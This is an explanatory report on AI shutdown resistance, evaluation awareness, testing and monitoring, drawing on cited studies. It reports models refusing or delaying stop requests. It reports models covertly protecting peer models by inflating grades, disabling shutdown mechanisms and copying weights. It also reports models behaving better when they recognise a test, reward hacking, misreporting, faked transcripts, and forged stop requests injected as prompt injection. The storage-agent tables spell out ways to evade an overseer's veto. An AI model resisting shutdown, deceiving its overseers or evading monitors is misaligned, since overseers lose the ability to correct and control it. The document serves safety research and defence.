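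Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested how much models care about such a grader. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One set of documents implied that graders reward a certain style of code while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

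grader gap = (share using the style when the grader prefers it) − (share using it when the other authority does)

If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its answers and the second in 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both authorities would have a gap of zero.

Højmark and colleagues measured this at several points in a capability-only training run of o3. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. Late in training, the model's beliefs about what the grader rewarded also affected whether it kept a promise to a supervisor much more than they had earlier.

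*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a similar trend. The model had to follow a simple instruction, but the prompt also hinted that a different answer would earn a reward. The model followed the hint more often late in the same kind of training than it had earlier. It sometimes did so even when the prompt stated that this would be misaligned or that a person would review its reasoning. It sometimes dismissed the threat of review as a bluff. The version of o3 that OpenAI released followed the hint less often, apparently because of later safety training.

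Neither experiment involved a shutdown, so the link to Palisade's results is indirect. But if the explanation is right, clear wording works because it changes which behavior the model predicts will earn a good grade, and it may fail when something else in the situation suggests different grading criteria. Rewarding models during training for stopping would be a more lasting fix, and OpenAI says it has started to do this.

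### Interrupting ordinary coding work

Palisade's maths task is a single artificial situation. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to turn almost any recording of an agent's work into a shutdown test, by cutting the recording at some point, inserting a request to stop, and asking a model to continue from there.

The study used 50 pieces of work from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs from real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 contains difficult command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The study tested seven models with six different requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The requests included a plain "Stop now, please", a report of a production failure, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget.

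A model could stop, delay, refuse, or first ask for a check of the request's digital signature to confirm that the trusted operator had sent it. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model delayed, refused or kept working. All the requests in these tests were genuine.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
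| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These rates are far below those Palisade reported for the strongest models of 2025. The tests differ too much to show that models have improved, because here every request was a direct order to stop and the model had an official way to obey it. Some rates were still much higher than the averages. Qwen failed to comply with 27% of the production-failure requests on Terminal-Bench and 18% of the plain requests to stop on SWE-chat.

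A second AI model sorted the reasons that the agents gave. On Terminal-Bench, the agents called the request suspicious in 39% of the non-compliant responses and put the task first in 22%. On SWE-chat, they put the task first in 26%. On SWE-bench, in 14% they said that the work was nearly finished, and in 52% they carried on without giving a reason. Kimi responded to the budget warning with "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another test, it confirmed that the request was genuine but delayed anyway because its fix was complete but not yet submitted.

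Stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the pattern of failures also suggests that unfinished work plays a part. Non-compliance was lowest in all three collections when the request explained that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. That shutdown was as final as the others, but it left nothing to finish. On SWE-bench, non-compliance also rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the recordings to 1.2% in the last. It did not rise on Terminal-Bench, mainly because Qwen most often treated requests as suspicious when they arrived early.

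Part of the non-compliance looks more like a mistake than resistance. In 19% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses, the model agreed to stop and asked for no extra time, but used the delay command. For the plain request to stop, the share was 46%. These mistakes also make it less alarming that 61% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses came after the model had confirmed the signature, since most of those responses used the delay command.

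The table understates the problem in a different way, because Biyani and colleagues left out of the non-compliance rate any replies that neither stopped nor did any work, such as empty or malformed ones. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek registered a stop in only 71.5% of tests and Qwen in 73.9%. To an operator who needs to stop an agent quickly, it makes little difference whether the agent refused or failed to fill in the right field.

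### Who is asking?

If a model obeys every request to stop, anyone who can put text in front of it can stop it. Agents read web pages, files and messages, and attackers sometimes hide instructions there, a technique called prompt injection. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but a genuine request to stop can look much the same when it arrives as plain text, so a model may ignore it too.

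Biyani and colleagues measured both errors in a smaller set of tests without the signature check. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, failed to stop in 23.0% of the Terminal-Bench cases, compared with 0% when it could check signatures. They also hid false stop requests, attributed to a "human overseer", in 32 places in the data that agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of the 32 cases and Fable 5 in one.

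The 0% and 23.0% figures are not quite comparable, because in the condition without the check, the researchers counted every reply that didn't register a stop as non-compliant, including malformed ones. The table below counts every failure to stop in both conditions.

| Model, on Terminal-Bench 2 | Failed to stop, with the check | Failed to stop, without it | False requests obeyed, of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
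| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 |

On this measure, Fable 5 still fails almost four times as often without the check. But DeepSeek stops much more reliably without it, perhaps because a longer list of commands gives it more ways to produce an invalid reply.

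The last two columns show the trade-off between obeying real stop requests and rejecting false ones. Without the check, Qwen and Fable 5 almost never stop for a false request but often ignore a real one, while Gemini nearly always stops for both. DeepSeek handles both kinds fairly well. Ignoring a real request would leave the drone firing after its operator had called it off, and obeying a false one would let an enemy ground it with a forged message.

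A signature should in principle remove the conflict, because the model no longer has to judge a request by how it sounds. Most models did stop more reliably for genuine requests when they could check them. However, the researchers planted false requests only in the tests without the check, so the experiment does not show how many a model would reject with it. The check also helps only if models use it. Qwen failed to comply in 29% of the Terminal-Bench cases where it had no confirmed signature and in 2% of those where it had one. Qwen chose when to check, so the difference may partly reflect which requests it was already likely to obey.

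### Protecting other models

In the experiments described so far, shutdown would have cut short the model's task. Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz instead tested what models do when completing their assigned task properly would cause another model to be shut down.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes scenarios set at a fictional AI company. In some, a model had to grade another model's work, and an honest grade would be low enough to trigger the other model's shutdown. In others, it had to manage the server that held the other model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and a routine clean-up would delete them. Nobody asked the first model to prevent either outcome.

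All seven models tested in the study tried to protect another model from being shut down at least some of the time. They inflated its grades, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had worked well with the other model, and Gemini 3 Pro copied the weights in up to 97% of trials. Some models cheated on the grading only when they thought nobody was watching. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused openly, calling the shutdown unethical and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

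The explanations that fit the maths task don't fit this case well. These models did their work wrongly to protect another model, whereas Palisade's resisted shutdown so that they could finish their work. A hidden grader would presumably reward accurate grading. Google DeepMind had reported in March that models rarely schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal, but Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language.

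There are other reasons for caution. The highest figures come from particular models in particular scenarios and are not averages. The models learned about their relationship with the other model from documents the researchers had placed in the environment. A friendly history with a colleague who is about to be deleted is a familiar plot, and a language model may have just continued the story. The team lists role-playing among its possible explanations, along with imitation of training data, an overgeneralised idea of harm from safety training, and a genuine motive to preserve models. Song says they do not know which is right.

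Fortune quotes the researchers' suggestion that the cause may be "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents". One could test this by replacing the other model with a human employee who is about to lose a job. If models inflated the human's grades as well, solidarity among AI systems would be a poor explanation. The team had not yet run that test.

The behaviour matters to anyone who uses one model to supervise another, whatever its cause. Gemini 3.1 Pro also frequently copied weights away when the team ran it in software that companies use to build real agents, so an unusual test environment does not fully explain it. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when it had information about another model, compared with 1% when it did not.

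Haiku's open refusals are much easier to deal with than the secret copying. The task doesn't get done, but the overseer learns of the disagreement and can assign the work to someone else.

### Before anyone asks

None of these experiments tests whether a model would prevent its operator from asking it to stop. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would count as fully compliant in their tests. Palisade's models could tamper with the shutdown mechanism, but only after a warning that the shutdown was coming. Hamilton's drone acts before any such warning, and so would an agent that used the kind of influence Clark worries about. Testing this would require letting the agent affect whether and when the overseer decides to intervene.

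The closest thing to a real case is one OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. An internal model working as a researcher's assistant read in a workplace chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered setting up an outside job to restart it, but dropped the idea. Instead, it saved notes for a handover, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. With the key, it updated its own configuration and moved itself to the new system. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at the company, did not consider this misaligned, but said that a model that prepares for shutdowns could make other incidents worse.

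This model asked for what it needed, and the researcher knew about the move. A less open attempt would be hard to detect with the tests described so far. *SurvAIval* (2026) sorts self-preservation into open objection, delay, covert conduct and direct interference with the shutdown mechanism. Covert conduct includes filtering a report, misstating a tool's result or claiming an action the agent never took. An agent could use any of these to make a shutdown seem unnecessary, and Biyani and colleagues' method would not detect it because it covers only the reply to a request.

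The tests also use goals that the researchers supply in the prompt. Biyani and colleagues warn that a model pursuing a misaligned goal from its training may resist more strongly, and rewording the instructions would not remove such a goal. Thorstad adds that Palisade's task involved no significant harm. A model that resists being stopped while solving maths problems might behave differently if continuing would hurt people, since most models have learned to avoid causing harm.

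The results also don't show how often deployed systems resist. Researchers choose situations likely to produce resistance, and *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that the experiments establish only that resistance is possible. The paper also notes that a model's output takes effect only when the surrounding program carries it out. Biyani and colleagues blocked the commands that their agents issued after a request to stop, so those agents completed no further work.

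## Can a bad objective be found before deployment?

People can find some bad objectives before deployment, and the easiest way is to work through the scoring on paper. Testing finds others, but it can miss a fault that appears only in a more capable model, in a situation nobody tried, or when the model detects no signs of a test.

### Working through the score

For each way an overseer can intervene, the deployer asks how much the intervention would lower the system's score and which actions would avoid that loss. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which was told to cut storage spending, earns a point for every dollar it takes off the monthly bill. It could save $3,000 by deleting files, including $1,200 from backups. It works under a veto rule and sends an administrator a notice an hour before each deletion.

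| What the administrator does | Cost to the agent's score | Actions that would avoid the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the notices | None directly, but reading leads to vetoes | Describe backups as duplicates, or send hundreds of notices at once |
| Vetoes the deletion of backups | 1,200 points | Send those notices at 3 a.m. |
| Stops the agent | Whatever it has not yet saved | Leave behind a scheduled job that goes on deleting |
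| Changes the score to protect backups | 1,200 points | Delete the backups before the change |

The agent may never do any of this, but the exercise doesn't require a working system, and most entries suggest a fix. Requiring approval makes it pointless to send notices at 3 a.m., and an agent without permission to schedule jobs can't leave a scheduled job behind. A separate program could write the notices so that the agent can't influence how they describe a file.

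Like a list of penalties, the last column includes only actions that somebody has thought of. The middle column is more dependable because it shows that the agent would gain 1,200 points by bypassing the veto, even if nobody has yet thought of a way to do it.

### Drawing the incentives

Causal influence diagrams are a formal version of this exercise. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses them to work out when an agent would gain by tampering with its own reward. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can influence another, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

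For a single deletion, the storage agent's diagram has two chains of solid arrows:

action → notice → veto → files deleted → reward

action → files deleted → reward

In the diagram, the action is a square, the reward is a diamond, and the other variables are circles. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its reward. Influence runs only along the arrows, so the agent can have such a goal only for variables on a path from its action to its reward. The veto is on such a path, so the agent may gain by using the notice to prevent a veto.

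Now suppose the deployer repeats the repair from the drone example, so that vetoed deletions earn the same points as completed ones:

action → reward

action → notice → veto → files deleted

The veto no longer affects the reward, so the agent can't raise its score by influencing the veto, however capable it becomes. But the agent now earns 1,200 points just for proposing to delete the backups, so the administrator has to catch every bad proposal.

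A diagram can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that an influence is possible. A careful administrator, for example, might check the files and ignore the wording of the notice.

The diagram must also include every arrow before it can rule out an incentive. Suppose the agent works for a second day and can again propose files that the administrator vetoed on the first. The first day's veto then affects the second day's reward, and the agent can gain by provoking vetoes. Or suppose the agent can edit the price list that a program uses to calculate the savings. This adds a path from the action through the price list to the reward, an example of what Everitt and colleagues call reward function tampering. Whoever draws the diagram can include this path only if they know that the agent can edit the price list.

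### Treating the reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) assume that the designer will miss some faults, so they change how the system interprets its reward. The system treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer considered. In their example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She never considers lava, so the reward has no sensible value for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight into it.

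Each reward in their model is a list of weights, for example one for each type of terrain. The robot considers many candidates for the list the designer really had in mind, and gives each one a probability:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate reward, w̃ is the written reward and M̃ is the set of training situations. φ̃ describes how a robot following the written reward behaves in training, such as how much grass and dirt it crosses on average, and w·φ̃ is the candidate's score for that behaviour. β is the designer's assumed skill. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more probable just by giving all behaviour a high score. P(w) is how likely the candidate seemed beforehand.

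A candidate objective is plausible if the behaviour the written reward produces in training scores highly under that objective, compared with the behaviour other written rewards would have produced.

Suppose two candidate objectives score grass and dirt the same way, but one has no penalty for lava and the other subtracts 100 points for crossing it. None of the training maps contained lava, so every training route gets the same score under both. If the two objectives seemed equally likely at the start, they still do. On a new map, the robot can reach the target in 4 steps by crossing lava or in 10 by going around it, and it loses a point for each step. Crossing scores −4 under one objective and −104 under the other, an average of −54. The detour scores −10 under both, so the robot takes the detour.

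If the robot gives the harmful candidate only a 5% chance, crossing has an average score of −9 and becomes the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. A robot that ranked routes by their worst plausible score would still go round.

In another of their tests, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for some squares, with one indicating grass and the other a target. A literal robot went to those squares, while the robot using inverse reward design went to a target that both sensors recognised.

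These experiments used small grid worlds, and an exact Z(w) quickly becomes hard to calculate because it requires working out the robot's behaviour under every reward the designer might have written. The robot also needs information about which situations the designer considered, and if it avoids everything new, it will avoid puddles as well as lava. The method doesn't help if the reward was already wrong in training, since it assumes that the designer's reward worked reasonably well there. For example, if the storage agent's deployer wrote its score for a system without backups, the agent should be cautious about backups. But if the original system had backups and the score still ignored their value, the agent would infer that they didn't matter.

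### A weaker model can pass

Tests can miss a bad objective when the model being tested isn't capable enough to exploit it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early systematic study of this problem. The researchers trained agents in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards for these tasks. Some gave the right aims the wrong weights, some measured the wrong thing, and one covered only part of the road network.

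Pan and colleagues then varied the agents' abilities, mainly by changing the size of their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

In one of these cases, the designer wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Suppose, for illustration, that nine cars are on a highway and the agent controls a tenth waiting to join. If it joins, all ten travel at 50 miles an hour. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine travel at 60 and the average rises to 54, although the tenth car never arrives. In the actual case, small neural networks let the car join, and larger ones stopped it. A deployer who tested only the small networks would have seen a well-behaved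 agent and no worsening trend to warn them.

More capable agents didn't always do worse. In Riverraid, larger networks did better on both scores when they were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible. For language models, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a weak positive relationship between reasoning effort and how often a model exploits its score, with large differences between models. Developers are still concerned about sudden changes, which Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of the company's own assessment. The safest course is to repeat the tests on the exact model that will be deployed, with the same tools and reasoning effort.

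### Models that recognise a test

A model may also pass because it has noticed the test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real use, using 413 tests and 333 real interactions. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. These scores measure how well models recognize tests when asked, but models may not consider whether they are being tested unless someone asks.

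Developers usually look for signs that a model recognizes a test in its written reasoning, which is becoming less informative. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%.

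Donnelly and colleagues then trained an open model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three families of tools that read a model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found a compliance gap above 1% in only five of 25 models. Donnelly and colleagues cite another study, in which adding remarks about a test to a model's reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on its answers. But a speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* says that when Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

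Some of the newest models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but the previous version's only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary task with a flawed grader, after an almost clean record on most of the environments built to catch cheating, so that record could partly reflect the model recognising that it was being tested.

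In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than the model would otherwise have made.

A model that recognizes it is being tested can bias the result in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) points out that a model may do things in a simulation that it wouldn't do to real people's computers, so the test overstates the danger. A test can also understate the danger, because a model that recognizes a test of its alignment may behave better than usual. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading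 model's alignment because the model talked about being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

### Tests built from real usage

Tests built from real conversations are much harder for a model to recognise. To make them, OpenAI takes ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, cuts each conversation off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

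When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Replayed conversations were much closer to real ones, within a factor of 2.6 on each of three measures of test awareness. Biyani and colleagues similarly found that their shutdown tests were harder to recognise as tests when the tests used recorded developer sessions.

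Replays also gave OpenAI better forecasts than a standard set of difficult prompts. When a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, replays had correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the standard prompts.

OpenAI established afterwards that the replays would also have revealed a reward hack in GPT-5.1, which was using its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replays were much worse at estimating how often this happened. For GPT-5.4, they predicted it in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

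Making a test more realistic can also lower the measured danger. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites tests of Gemini agents in which realistic surroundings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced sabotage to near zero.

### Putting the overseer in the test

A simulator that doesn't include an overseer can't reveal an attack on one, however realistic the rest is. This was one of the problems with the drone story. Replayed conversations have the same limitation, because the model can't change what came before its reply and the test usually ends before anyone responds.

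Suppose the storage agent's testers replace the administrator with a script that reads every notice instantly and vetoes every deletion of a backup. The agent gains nothing by sending notices at 3 a.m., so the test can't show whether it would do so with a human administrator. Based on the table of interventions, the testers could add an administrator who sleeps, gets tired and believes the notices, and a scheduler the agent can reach. A second model could play the administrator, but the result would then depend on how well it imitated a tired person.

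Testing on the live system would be realistic, but Williams and colleagues point out that the test could then cause the harms it is meant to predict. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected.

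OpenAI had a second model imitate an agent's tools, giving it a copy of the code the agent was working on, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then had to pick the real run from a pair. It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

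On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked without checking back for further directions (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). The model had been expected to improve most on its predecessor at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*).

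So testing before release can catch serious faults, and a company can act on the result even when it has a strong commercial reason to launch. The case is less informative about objectives, because OpenAI has publicly explained what the model did but not whether a misspecified reward or a wrongly learned goal caused the behavior.

### Releasing in stages

Deployers can limit the damage from faults that tests miss by giving the system few permissions at first and adding more in stages, provided the system can't get round them. The storage agent might spend its first month only proposing deletions for a person to carry out. In the second month, it could move files to a holding folder, from which the administrator can restore them for 30 days. After that, it could delete files itself, starting with temporary files.

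Developers can also limit who uses a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for access to Mythos. This mainly protects against harmful users, and it wouldn't stop a trusted user's agent from deleting the backups.

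A system's good record at one stage of deployment can be poor evidence of how it will behave at the next. While the storage agent can only propose deletions, it gains nothing by sending a notice at 3 a.m., because no file is deleted until somebody acts. It has an incentive to send such notices only once it has permission to delete files itself. The deployer should therefore work through the table again before granting each new permission, and keep monitoring the system afterwards.

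### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If it fails with probability *p* on each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean run of *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000. This means that a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test.

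| Tests passed without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this rate would produce in a million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Even a very long test run without failures doesn't rule out rare disasters in a system with millions of users. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time.

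The tests also have to be independent. If the 3,000 tests are 30 prompts run 100 times each, and the prompt determines whether the system fails, the deployer has only 30 independent results. The system could still fail on nearly 10% of the prompts it will receive.

Finally, the figure applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If the administrator was alert in every test but is asleep during 5% of real use, the system could fail every time in that 5%. Its overall failure rate could then be about 5.1%, roughly 50 times the limit the tests seemed to establish. The problem is greater for a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, because almost all of its real use would fall outside the tested conditions.

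## What can monitoring catch, and how soon?

Monitoring can catch harmful actions that leave a visible sign, but it usually raises many false alarms for each correct one, and the alarm often comes after the action. Its advantage over testing is that it covers real use. For example, the storage agent's deployer doesn't have to simulate a tired administrator in a test if a monitor is running when the real administrator falls asleep.

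According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a system is monitorable to the degree that people can use its actions, outputs and other evidence to tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, a computer science paper from 2000, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a system's steps and halt the system before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has a record of what the system has done so far. It has no information about what the system will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. It can therefore enforce a rule only if every violation shows at a definite point:

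if a run σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, … breaks the rule, then there is a step i such that every run starting with σ₁, …, σᵢ breaks it

Computer scientists call this kind of rule a safety property, a term with a narrower meaning than "safety" in everyday use. Some possible rules for the drone show the difference.

| Rule | Can a monitor enforce it by watching and halting? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never fire at a site after a veto | Yes | The launch command would break the rule, and the monitor can block it |
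| Destroy every approved site eventually | No | However long the drone has waited, it might still do so |
| Destroy every approved site within 20 minutes | No | The violation shows at minute 20, but halting the drone doesn't stop the clock |
| Never time a strike to avoid a veto | No | The answer depends on what the drone would have done with a different operator |

Schneider applies the point in the last row to leaks of secret information. A secret has leaked if the visible output would have differed had the secret been different, and a single run can't show that. The storage agent's 3 a.m. notices raise the same difficulty, because the log looks identical whether the agent was avoiding the administrator or just happened to reach that file at 3 a.m. So no monitor of this kind can directly enforce a rule against pursuing the wrong objective.

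The deployer can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as no notices between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. This blocks the evasion, but it also blocks all harmless notices during those hours. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, but that the stricter rule may forbid a lot of acceptable behaviour or, in the extreme case, forbid the system from doing anything.

Even a rule with the right form can be hard to write down. In one of Schneider's examples, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and, if it has, halt the program when it tries to send something. But "send" is hard to define, because a system may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and the rule works only if the definition includes them all. OpenAI's agents found an obscure one in May, when they began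 leaving each other notes on a service for distributing software packages.

The monitor also has to observe each relevant step before it takes effect and have enough control to stop the system. It can observe some events but not prevent them. For example, it can record that a drone's radio link has dropped, but halting the drone doesn't restore the link. A monitor that can issue its own commands can enforce somewhat more, such as a rule that a drone must return home after losing contact.

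Finally, the system must not be able to alter the monitor or what the monitor receives. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display them as critical to security. For example, a monitor that read only the transcript entries that agents faked in July would have been checking work that never happened.

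### Nine real alarms in a thousand

Developers can't write exact rules for most harmful behaviour, so they often have a second AI model judge what the first one is doing. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the second model typically reviews both the first model's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. Such a monitor will miss some harmful actions and flag some harmless ones. If harmful actions are rare, false alarms can far outnumber real ones even when the monitor flags only a small share of harmless actions.

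Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful actions but also flags about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones, so only about one in 112 alarms is real.

In general, if a share *h* of actions is harmful, and the monitor flags a share *s* of harmful actions and a share *f* of harmless ones, then

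share of alarms that are real = *hs* / (*hs* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Here *h* is 0.0001, *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.01, so the share is about 0.9%. The next table shows how the share changes with a better monitor, and how long a person would take to review the alarms at five minutes each.

| Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
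| 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 84 hours |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

Reviewers' workload depends heavily on the monitor's false alarm rate and would hardly change even if the monitor caught every harmful action. The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but the monitor then misses more harmful actions.

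The deployer could also send the alarms to a second monitor. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, it would pass on about 8 real alarms and 10 false ones. Monitors that use similar models will probably share some mistakes, though, so the improvement would be smaller.

Anthropic searched its records in two stages for more cases like the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests. The first stage scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts, which would have taken one person more than 400 years of full-time work at five minutes each. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

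Anthropic searched this widely because an earlier scan had been incomplete. That scan covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company believed Claude could have had internet access, and it found three of the incidents. It left out a set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have access. One of them contained a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic did not find until August at the earliest. A monitor's detection rate applies only to the runs it covers, so closing a gap in coverage can matter more than slightly improving accuracy.

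Monitoring works better against harm that takes many steps, because each step gives the monitor another chance. If it has only a 20% chance of flagging each step of a ten-step attack, and the chances are independent, it will flag at least one step 89% of the time:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

The monitor's chances to catch a problem may not be independent, since a false explanation that gets past it at the first step may also get past it at later steps. If the storage agent can delete all the backups with one command, the monitor gets only one chance.

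### The people who read the alarms

A reviewer who dismissed all 1,009 alarms without reading them would be right 99.1% of the time. A reviewer who reads them all carefully will find a real one about every nine hours. If tired reviewers recognise only two-thirds of the real alarms, the monitor and reviewers together catch 6 of the 10 harmful actions instead of 9.

People are bad at monitoring. Experiments since the 1940s have found that people who watch for rare signals begin to miss more of them, often within the first half-hour. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on people who supervise automated systems. It finds that people become complacent, checking a system less than they should, mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias leads people to overlook problems the system didn't point out, and to follow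 its advice when the advice is wrong.

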